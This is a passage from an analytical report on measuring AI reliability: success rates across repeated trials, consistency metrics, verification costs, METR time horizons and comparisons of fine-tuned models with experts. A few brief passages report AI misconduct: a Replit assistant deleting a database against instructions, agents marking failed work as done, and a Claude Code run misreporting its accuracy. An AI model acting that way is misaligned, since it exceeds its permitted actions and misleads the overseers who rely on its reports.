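The best model was therefore right every time on about 92% of the families. Kelly and colleagues also report results for twelve representative models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These scored between 98.5% and 100% when one right answer was enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when every answer had to be right. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% on the easier measure and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led overall.

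A model that answers correctly 97% of the time gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Rojas writes that the best model gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong, but that figure, 7.6%, is a share of families. The leading models got between 2% and 4% of single answers wrong.

Kelly and colleagues' family scores also combine repeated runs of a question with variants of it, though this report treats each variant as a separate task. A model could fail a family because it answered the same question differently on different runs, or because it always failed one variant. Those failures need different remedies, so a report on expert tasks should list them separately.

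The failure rate on easy questions in general is probably lower than these figures. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text, so the results are weaker evidence about expert work that involves only text. But the inconsistency can't be explained by the work being too difficult, because the five best models each gave at least one right answer in every family.

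### One number for consistency

Rabanser and colleagues reduce the spread to one number, which they call *outcome consistency*. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the task's success rate, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every trial has the same result and 0 if half the trials succeed.

The formula rescales the chance that two trials of a task agree. For Model A, two trials of the same task both succeed 9% of the time and both fail 49% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, the same as (2 × 0.3 − 1)². Model B's trials of the same task always agree, so its outcome consistency is 1.

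With few trials, the measure comes out too high, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. If the true value is C and the tester runs K trials per task, the expected result is C + (1 − C) ÷ K. Model A would score about 0.33 after five trials per task and 0.24 after ten. To remove the bias, the tester can take the share of pairs of trials with the same outcome on each task, double it and subtract 1. When every model gets the same number of trials, the bias doesn't change the expected ranking, but it shrinks the differences between models. With the five trials that Rabanser and colleagues used, it shrinks differences in outcome consistency by a fifth.

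Their main finding is that accuracy rose substantially across 15 models released over the 24 months up to the middle of 2026, but a broader reliability score rose only a little. The score gives equal weight to consistency (of outcomes, methods and costs), robustness when tools fail or somebody rewords the instructions, and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Its gains were moderate on τ-bench, the customer-service test, and barely visible on GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and working with files.

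Newer models' scores improved noticeably for matching stated confidence to average success rate, but much less for producing the same outcome twice. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each trial but carry them out in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents need steadier planning as well as better choices.

The study is limited to two tests, one of them with only 26 tasks, and one agent program for each. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other programs could give quite different results and that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which don't allow this and ran with their makers' default settings. This may have made newer models look less consistent than older ones.

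Outcome consistency can also fall when a model gets better. If a model that always failed a task improves and succeeds half the time, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0, though almost any user would prefer the improved version. Some loss of consistency is therefore likely as models begin to solve tasks they could never solve before, which may partly explain the slow progress. A report that gives outcome consistency should always put the success rate next to it.

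Consistency may also have changed in models newer than those Rabanser and colleagues tested, the latest of which were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the Thinkingbox results, the share of tasks with mixed results falls from 66% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-6 Astra. But this compares only two models on one test, and GPT-6 Astra had the lower success rate. Kimi-K3, also a recent model, had mixed results on 80% of the tasks. Consistency seems to vary a lot between current models, so a buyer should measure it rather than infer it from a model's release date.

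### Charts that show the spread

A single number can't show which tasks the AI succeeds at or how close its failures came. The right chart depends on whether each trial is marked pass/fail or given a score.

#### Pass-or-fail results on many tasks

A *histogram* of success rates per task shows how many tasks had no successes, one success, and so on. For Models A and B, the bars would have about these heights:

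| Successes in ten trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, number of tasks | 3 | 12 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, number of tasks | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Model B's chart has a bar at each end, while Model A's has a single hump. The hump is wide even though Model A has the same chance of success on every task. Luck alone gives it no successes on about three tasks and more than five successes on about five others, so a developer would be wrong to say that Model A "usually solves" any of those five.

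To guard against this, the tester can overlay the real histogram with the one that luck alone would produce at the model's average success rate (as in the row for Model A). If the real bars spread wider, the tasks differ in difficulty for the model. Five trials per task give only six possible bars, so a histogram needs ten or more trials per task to show much.

Tasks in the bar at zero, which the model never solved, may be faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys or unclear instructions. They found that every model was significantly more accurate on the corrected set than on the full one. An expert should therefore attempt the tasks in the zero bar, or at least read them, before the tester reports that the model can't do them.

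If the test covers several fields, each field should have its own histogram. For fewer than about 20 tasks, a list of tasks and their success counts is easier to read.

#### Scored results

When trials receive a score, the clearest chart has one dot for every trial and a line at the expert standard. Suppose that the fine-tuned model in the first example works on a task where the expert standard is a score of 1.0. Here are two sets of ten scores that it might have produced:

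| Score | Near misses | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | | ● |
| 1.3 | | ● |
| 1.1 | ● | ● |
| **1.0 (expert standard)** | ●● | |
| 0.9 | ●●●● | |
| 0.8 | ●●● | |
| 0.2 | | ● |
| 0.1 | | ●●● |
| 0 | | ●●● |

Both sets contain three successes in ten. In the first, every failure came close, and a slightly lower standard would have raised the success rate from 30% to 70% or 100%. In the second, the model did excellent work or almost none, and no reasonable change to the standard would alter the success rate. If a person finishes the model's work, the failures in the first set may still save time, while those in the second are nearly worthless. A drawn chart should space the scores to scale, so the large gap in the second column is obvious.

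Dots are hard to read with dozens of trials or several models. A summary can instead show the median, the quartiles (the scores that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the trials) and the best run, with a line across them marking the expert standard.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Best of ten | Expert standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
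| All or nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

A summary that gives the median, upper quartile and best run shows roughly how often the model reached the expert standard. If the median is above the standard, the model succeeded in at least half of its trials. If the standard falls between the median and the upper quartile, it succeeded in about a quarter to a half of them. If the best run is above the standard but the upper quartile is not, it succeeded in fewer than about a quarter.

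With ten trials this reading is only approximate, because programs calculate quartiles in different ways. In the table, the upper quartile is the middle score of the upper five trials. Another common method interpolates between neighbouring scores and gives 0.875 for the second row, which is below the expert standard. The report should name the method or show the dots as well.

The label for the best run should always include the number of trials, as in "best of ten". If the chart includes human experts, it should show their median, quartiles and best attempt in the same way, with the number of attempts.

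## Matching the claim to the success rate

The fine-tuned model succeeded in three of ten trials, which supports some claims about it and rules out others. The three questions behind "expert-level" lead to four claims, listed below from weakest to strongest. The extra claim is needed because success within several attempts has to be stated separately.

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs | Do three successes in ten trials support it? |
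|---|---|---|
| It has met the expert standard at least once | One genuine success | Yes |
| It can meet the standard within k attempts if someone picks the best | A high pass@k, and a tested way to recognise a success | Only if such a way exists |
| It usually meets the standard | A confidence interval wholly above 50% | No, though they don't rule it out |
| It meets the standard dependably | A required success rate fixed in advance, and enough trials to show it | No, and they rule it out |

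A person should read the record of a lone success before counting it, since the scoring program may have accepted a wrong answer. The task must also be impossible to pass by guessing. A model that guesses on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time, so succeeding in a minority of trials is no evidence that it knows the answers.

The fine-tuned model's pass@5 of 92% is useful only if a person or program can pick out a good attempt from the five. A tester who claims that the model succeeds within five attempts should therefore also measure how often that checker accepts good attempts and how often it accepts bad ones.

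"Dependably" has no definite meaning without a stated success rate. With 95% confidence, it takes 29 trials without a failure to show a success rate above 90%, 59 to show one above 95%, and 299 to show one above 99%. A model with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in three or fewer of ten trials only about once in 100,000 such tests, so the fine-tuned model isn't dependable on this task in any ordinary sense.

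### Why a minority of successes can matter

Someone who wants to misuse a model can run it again after a failure. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. This is why Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in AISI's network simulation mattered.

The measured rate may also be too low because of weak elicitation. Changing only the agent program nearly doubled Devstral-2's success rate. To limit this problem, METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose an agent program for a new model and fix failures that don't reflect the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each test task and checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. A determined user with more time and money could still do better, for example by training the model further.

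Agents that succeed less than half the time can be valuable in ordinary work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The March figures were 23% and 13%. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

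These are a company's estimates about its own products, and the researchers didn't have to give anything up. Some of the value presumably comes from shorter tasks and from work where a person steps in. Even so, the answers suggest that people who can check the results and try again highly value an agent that fails at most of its longer tasks.

### Why it isn't enough to call a model expert-level

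Someone who relies on a single result from the fine-tuned model gets work below the expert standard 70% of the time. If a hospital runs the model once on a patient's scan, the patient doesn't benefit from better readings the model might have produced on other runs.

The user may not notice the failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. In most of the failed Thinkingbox trials, the agent marked the work as done at the end. Some failures do lasting damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it. They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

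Stating the question a report is meant to answer resolves much of the disagreement between the two sides. A safety assessor wants to know whether someone who keeps trying could get expert-level work from the model, while a hospital wants to know whether the next result will be expert-level. A 30% success rate can justify answering yes to the assessor and no to the hospital.

One remaining disagreement is about how far above the measured success rate a determined user could get. An assessor who adds no margin for this may miss a real danger, but a large margin could lead them to call almost any model dangerous. The only good way to settle this is to try stronger elicitation and see how much the rate rises.

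Testers should not use "expert-level" alone to describe a model that reached that level in only a minority of trials. Most readers of a report on professional work will take the phrase to mean that the model usually succeeds, much as people often judge surgeons by their usual performance. It could also reasonably describe the model's best performance, since people often judge athletes that way.

### The cost of finding the good attempts

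Best-of-k results are only useful if someone can recognise a success. This is sometimes easy. A program that checks formal proofs accepts only valid ones, and an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked. But most fields have no perfect check, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

One option is to run the model many times and take its most common answer, but this can fail when right answers are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and on many of them the model produced some right answers but too few for the right answer to be the most common. At a 30% success rate, this method works only if no single wrong answer comes up more often than the right one. The method is also hard to apply to work such as software repair, where two correct attempts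 may look quite different.

Otherwise, an expert has to check each attempt. Suppose that an attempt costs $20 and a check costs $100. If the expert's checks are always right, then:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ success rate

If each attempt costs $120, including $100 for checking, the average cost per success is $120 ÷ 0.3, or $400, at a 30% success rate and about $133 at 90%. Because most of the money pays for checking, making attempts cheaper to generate wouldn't help much. Even if generating them were free, each success would cost about $333 at the 30% rate. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and discovery, likewise concludes that verification becomes the limit when checking costs far more than generating.

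Whether $400 is a good price depends on what the job would cost without the model. If an expert could do it from scratch for $300, the model would save money only if it succeeded more than 40% of the time.

The cost per success also depends on how the successes are spread over tasks. If a buyer allows up to three attempts at each task, Model A, which has a 30% chance on every task, still costs $400 per success. Model B costs $960 because the buyer pays for three attempts at each of the 70 tasks it can never do.

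### What happens when the check accepts bad work

Experts sometimes accept bad work, and so do automatic tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the accepted work is right:

share of accepted work that is right = p × T ÷ (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the model's success rate, T is the chance that the checker accepts a good result, and F is the chance that it accepts a bad one. Suppose the expert accepts all good work and 10% of bad work, at the same prices as before.

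| Success rate | Cost per correct result | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $133 | 1% |
| 60% | $200 | 6% |
| 30% | $400 | 19% |
| 10% | $1,200 | 47% |
| 5% | $2,400 | 66% |

At a 30% success rate, 100 attempts produce 30 good results and 70 bad ones. The expert accepts all 30 good results and seven of the bad ones, so seven of the 37 accepted results are wrong. The success rate is a third of what it is at 90%, but the share of accepted results that are wrong is 17 times as high. The buyer also pays more for each correct result.

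The table assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept bad work from any model. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models do worse than the table implies. They had models write at least 200 programs per task in one set of short programming tasks and 50 per task in another. A basic set of tests acted as the checker, and a much larger hidden set showed which accepted programs were correct. The less often a model was right at the first attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For some weaker models, even unlimited retries could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of this effect came from tasks whose basic tests were poor.

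More retries can also make the accepted work worse. The next table gives the expected results for Model A and Model B on 100 tasks each. For each task, the same expert, who accepts 10% of bad work, checks the attempts one at a time and stops at the first one that seems good.

| Attempts allowed per task | Model A: right and wrong results accepted | Model B: right and wrong results accepted |
|---|---|---|
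| 1 | 30 right, 7 wrong | 30 right, 7 wrong |
| 3 | 61 right, 14 wrong | 30 right, 19 wrong |
| 10 | 80 right, 19 wrong | 30 right, 46 wrong |

With Model A, 19% of the accepted results are wrong however many attempts the buyer allows. With Model B, the share rises from 19% to 60% as the buyer allows more attempts, because the model only retries tasks it can't do, and each retry gives the expert another chance to accept a bad result.

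*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, based on human experts re-marking a sample of accepted answers. The more attempts it took to get both accepted and rejected answers to a problem, the larger the share of accepted answers that were wrong. AI judges underestimated the number of errors.

A buyer should therefore limit the number of retries. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best limit by giving one point for a correct program and subtracting up to eight points for a wrong one that passed the basic tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free, and sometimes it was zero. They tested models that are now old on short tasks, so the exact limits may not apply to current expert work. In the invented example, a single attempt at a 30% success rate is worth accepting on average only if the loss from a wrong result is less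 than about 4.3 times the gain from a right one, compared with 90 times at a 90% success rate.

Repeating a check on the same result doesn't always help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example with a 40% success rate and a checker that accepts 90% of good results. Of the bad results, 60% are convincing enough to pass a check three times in four, while the rest rarely pass. After one check, 56% of the accepted work is right. If many checks decide by majority vote, the figure falls to 50%, because the convincing bad results now pass every time. A different kind of check would probably help more than repeating the same one.

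### ResearchGym: one strong run in fifteen

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, tested whether an agent running GPT-5 could carry out machine learning research. They took five papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's own method, but kept the data, the scoring scripts and the older baseline methods. The agent had to devise a method that beat the strongest baseline, and the paper's published result served as a reference solution. The agent attempted each task three times, with up to 12 hours and $10 of model use per run.

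The agent improved on the baseline in one of its 15 runs. On average, it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, such as testing its method on an additional dataset. A sub-task counted as completed if the agent produced a valid result, even a poor one.

The successful run was on a task about explaining predictions made from time series, which are measurements taken over time. The task has two main scores, and higher is better on both.

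| | CPD (A) | CPD (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Strongest baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Reference solution | 0.463 | 0.602 |

The agent easily beat the reference solution on one score but fell below even the baseline on the other. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement over the baseline, which is the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss. They describe the agent's method as new and complementary to the one they had removed.

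They conclude that leading agents "can occasionally reach state-of-the-art performance, but do so unreliably". That wording fits the record well, because the agents succeeded at least once but not dependably. Their statement that the run "surpasses" the published solution needs a qualification, because the run did better on one score and on the average, but not on both scores.

Other results from the same test could mislead a reader. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the best run had an accuracy of 80.4%, below the 86.8% of the baseline that came with the task. That run also reached 94% of the reference score, which sounds close to expert level.

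Garikaparthi and colleagues also checked whether weak elicitation had caused the failures. They gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results didn't improve. In separate runs, they told the agent the main idea behind the removed method. In two cases the agent got the suggested method working, but its scores stayed below the baseline. This suggests that the agent had more trouble carrying out research than finding ideas.

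OpenAI's agent program Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, averaged 62% of the reference score, compared with 39% for the GPT-5 agent. But Codex had a newer model and twice the time and money, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from better elicitation.

A run with the agent program Claude Code shows why someone has to check a success before counting it. On a task of matching images with text, the agent reported 79.0% accuracy at finding the text for an image and 79.3% at finding the image for a text. The two figures came from different configurations, each of which scored 0.1% in the other direction. Garikaparthi and colleagues rejected the result.

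### How METR's success levels change the claim

METR's time horizons show how much a claim about a model can depend on the chosen success rate. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes a skilled person, then finds the task lengths at which the predicted chance is 50% and 80%.

METR published its first figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, using its original set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, which was a record, and the 80% horizon as 27 minutes, which was about the same as for older models. A company could therefore report a large advance or almost none, depending on which figure it chose.

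Two points are enough to work out the rest of the curve. The 30% and 90% figures below come from extending it and are not METR's measurements.

| Chance of success | Length of task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 20 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |

The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The 20-hour figure is also doubtful because the test had few tasks of that length.

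Even the 80% horizon of 27 minutes is less certain than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. The 27-minute figure falls within this range, so a small change in a model's success rate could move its 80% horizon by many minutes.

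A model can succeed every time on some tasks close in length to its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR has since measured newer models on a larger set of tasks. In January, it re-estimated 14 models on this set, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because there are few long tasks and the figures for how long many of them take humans are guesses. When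 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers models' ability to help with AI research, which is getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update shows recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal's headline omits the success rate. If this is a 50% horizon, like METR's best-known figures, the models would still fail at about half of such tasks.

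Agents do worse on OpenAI's internal research work. They succeed on 46% of two- to four-hour tasks, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is probably under four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. He finds that the length of internal OpenAI tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

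This is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to everyday work, but it doesn't show that they are wrong for METR's own tasks. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Anyone reporting a time horizon therefore needs to state the kind of work as well as the success level.

### Are experts' failures easier to predict?

Human experts fail often too, as they did on RE-Bench, so a model's failures alone don't show that it is below expert level. A common reply is that people's failures are easier to predict. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan can ask for a second opinion, but a model may give a wrong reading without indicating any uncertainty.

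Some evidence supports the part about AI. Rabanser and colleagues write that predictability and consistency both urgently need research. To calculate *discrimination*, one of their measures of predictability, they pair each success with each failure and find the percentage of pairs in which the model was more confident about the success. The fine-tuned model's three successes and seven failures make 21 such pairs. A score of 100% would mean that the model was more confident about every success than about any failure, and 50% would be no better than chance.

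Garikaparthi and colleagues saw overconfidence in many ResearchGym runs, but they didn't measure how often it occurred. One agent predicted that its results "should improve substantially" when they were near zero. Over a period of hours, another checked a log file at least six times after it had stopped changing and assumed that the program was still running.

AI failures are partly predictable, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models. A manager who knows these rates can predict a good deal from the kind of task alone. Testers can also run a model repeatedly on one task to see whether it always fails.

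The part about human experts has much less support. Rabanser et al. and Garikaparthi et al. tested only AI agents. The METR contractors in the study by Kwa et al. sometimes gave up early, which an employer would notice, but they also sometimes guessed, and an employer might miss that. The reply is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show that experts are better than models at detecting their own failures.

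A fair test would give experts and models the same tasks, ask each how confident they are before the work is scored, and compare how well their confidence separates successes from failures. The answer could change how people use a model with a low success rate. Suppose the fine-tuned model was confident in 80% of its successes and only 10% of its failures. If a user accepted only the results it was confident in, 77% of those would meet the expert standard by the formula for imperfect checks, compared with 30% of all its results.

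## What published tests show about fine-tuned models and experts

In several published tests, a fine-tuned model's average score beat that of human experts or a threshold its users had set. On average across the tasks, the models succeeded in most trials. But in most of the tests, the model attempted each task only once or an unreported number of times. Those tests therefore don't show whether a fine-tuned model reaches the expert standard in most trials of any particular task, or whether it can do the hardest tasks at all.

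### Filtering documents at Bridgewater

The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model that could pick out the documents worth an investor's time. Its researchers describe the result in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026. They tested six kinds of work:

- deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional
- deciding whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going
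- deciding whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- deciding whether a research document contains any new analysis besides its standard text, and finding the last page of that analysis
- finding where the standard text begins in a document
- finding where the standard text begins in an email

The researchers call these six tasks, but here each document counts as a task. A trial succeeds if the model's label matches the one Bridgewater's investors chose.

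| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude and GPT models with a basic prompt | about 50% |
| The same models with prompts written by experts | mid-70s |
| The best of these general models | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before fine-tuning | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after fine-tuning | 84.7% |

Only the fine-tuned model met the researchers' threshold of 80%, which they describe as the accuracy investors expect from a system they could trust in their daily work.

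Its training depended on good labels. Outside contractors labelled the first documents, often wrongly. The researchers trained a model on those labels, found the documents where its answers still differed from theirs, and sent only those to investors for a decision. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

The 80% bar is not a human baseline. The researchers call the work trivial for investors but give no score for an investor who labels the same documents without seeing the existing labels. A model with 84.7% accuracy is clearly worse than an investor if two investors would agree on 95% of the documents, but it may be as good if they would agree on only 80%. The result therefore supports the claim that the model is accurate enough for Bridgewater's purposes, but not the claim that it matches Bridgewater's investors.

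The researchers also don't report a confidence interval or the number of documents, trials per document or training seeds. If the test had fewer than about 280 documents, spread evenly over the six kinds of work, the Wilson interval around 84.7% would include 80%. The fine-tuned model leads the best general model by 6.5 points, which is less than the gap between the best and worst training seeds of the Greek model described earlier. Bridgewater's model may vary less, but one score isn't enough to tell.

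The developers ran the test themselves. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that this isn't an independent comparison, since both companies have an interest in selling their products. Thinking Machines, for example, sells Tinker, the service Bridgewater used for the training.

An average over six kinds of work can also hide poor accuracy on one of them. A model with 90% accuracy on five and 58% on the sixth would average 84.7% too.

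### Why 85% accuracy is not an 85% chance on every task

A model with a score like Bridgewater's may have a higher or lower chance of getting a particular document right, though readers often assume the chance is about 85% for any given document. In an invented example, three models attempt 100 tasks once each, 80 of them routine and 20 hard.

| | 80 routine tasks | 20 hard tasks | Expected score |
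|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 85% chance on each | 85% chance on each | 85% |
| Model D | Always succeeds | 25% chance on each | 85% |
| Model E | Always succeeds | Always solves five, never solves 15 | 85% |

Only Model C fits the usual reading. Model D succeeds on every hard task, but only in a minority of trials, and Model E can't do most of the hard tasks at all. For a company that pays experts mainly for the hard tasks, the relevant figure is the 25%, not the 85%.

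The overall score also depends on how many hard tasks the tester included. With 50 routine and 50 hard tasks, Model D would score 62.5%, though it would be no worse at either kind of task.

A model like this can even beat experts on average while being far worse at the work that requires expertise. Suppose the experts solve all 20 hard tasks but make careless mistakes on 20 routine ones. They score 80%, so one could truthfully report that Model D outperformed them, even though they solved four times as many hard tasks.

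Scoring the hard and routine tasks separately removes much of this confusion. Even with one trial per task, Model C would solve about 17 of the hard tasks and the other two models about five each. Distinguishing Model D from Model E still requires repeated trials. The tester should decide which tasks are hard before running the model, so that the model's failures don't influence the choice. That decision could be based on how long experts take or how often they fail.

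### Predicting the results of experiments

The best-known earlier comparison is *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues. They took 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal and wrote a second version of each with a different result, such as a decrease in place of an increase. The test-taker had to pick the real abstract, so guessing would score 50%.

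| Test-taker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 171 neuroscientists | 63.4% |
| 15 general language models, on average | 81.4% |
| Mistral-7B before fine-tuning | 83% |
| BrainGPT (Mistral-7B fine-tuned on neuroscience papers) | 86% |

BrainGPT was fine-tuned on 1.3 billion tokens of text from 100 journals. It scored almost 23 percentage points above the experts' average, but the same model was already nearly 20 points ahead before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning added three points, or six questions out of 200.

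BrainGPT's six-question gain may not be reliable. Luo and colleagues report a highly significant effect of fine-tuning, but they tested how probable the correct abstracts were under the model, not how many questions it got right. The difference in accuracy would be significant if BrainGPT got six questions right that the original model had missed and lost none (p = 0.03), but not if it gained ten and lost four (p = 0.18).

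A program used BrainGPT to calculate how improbable each version of the abstract was, a measure called *perplexity*, and chose the less improbable one. BrainGPT itself wrote no answers. This method involves no random draw, so one trial per question is enough. Apart from small rounding differences, a second trial would give the same 172 right answers and 28 wrong ones. The uncertainty comes from the number of questions, with a Wilson interval of about 81% to 90% for 172 out of 200, and from the training, since Luo and colleagues mention no additional training seeds. Someone who put the same questions to the model in a chat would be testing a different system and could get less reliable answers.

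The neuroscientists had about ten years of experience on average, but each answered only a few questions, not necessarily in their own specialty. When Luo and colleagues counted only the answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for that question, accuracy rose slightly, to 66.2%. The researchers also excluded anyone who admitted to using outside sources. Neuroscientists can look things up at work, so they would probably score higher there than the human baseline.

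People and the models mostly found different questions hard, with an average correlation of 0.15. A model that beats the experts on average may therefore miss questions that most of them would get right.

Later work raised doubts about what a high score on this test means. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models that were trained on scientific text written backwards and also did very well on the test. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners, whether or not the text is structured like human language. If so, a high score is weak evidence that a model could do other parts of a neuroscientist's job.

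#### The same test for AI research

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a system that predicts which of two AI research ideas did better in experiments, based on descriptions of both. It combines a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 with a program that searches earlier papers. After training on 6,000 past comparisons, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer ones.

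For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues selected 45 difficult pairs of ideas about language models. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, and their majority vote was the main expert standard.

| Predictor | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| The best expert for each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

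The majority did no better than a coin toss, so beating it doesn't require much skill. The best experts are harder to beat, but Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on these same pairs, which makes them look better than they are. The system got two more pairs right than they did. The Wilson interval for its accuracy is about 50% to 77%, so 45 pairs are too few to show that it is better than a good expert.

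The test was stricter for the system than for the experts, who answered only once. Wen and colleagues asked the system about each pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and counted a success only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, for a similar job. It was right on 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Their main comparison is with another model, so it doesn't show how the fine-tuned model compares with researchers. But they sorted their 869 test pairs by the gap between the two results, from 494 close pairs to 91 with a wide gap, so hard and easy predictions can be scored separately.

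### Forecasting world events

Forecasting studies often compare a model with a prediction market or a crowd. Either is usually harder to beat than a single expert, because it combines many people's judgements.

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

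In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 35 billion parameters scored 0.147 on 126 questions, where lower scores are better. It beat several much larger general models, including GPT-5.5, but did worse than market prices at the same deadline, which scored 0.134. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, scoring 0.254 against 0.256. The human crowd was probably still ahead, since it scored 0.232 on a harder subset where every score was worse than on the full set.

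A third article reports gains from fine-tuning but doesn't compare the fine-tuned model with people. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, fine-tuned the model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, which put it level with the best general models. The article also says that Mantic beat most professional forecasters in a major tournament in the autumn of 2025, but Mantic used no fine-tuned model there. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe another trained forecaster and note that its performance in expert tournaments remains untested.

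A Brier score can't be converted into a success rate. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. To get a success rate, a tester could run the model several times on each question and count how often its forecast scored better than the market's. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses a suitable design, with four trials for each forecast date on 230 events.

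### When readers prefer the model's prose

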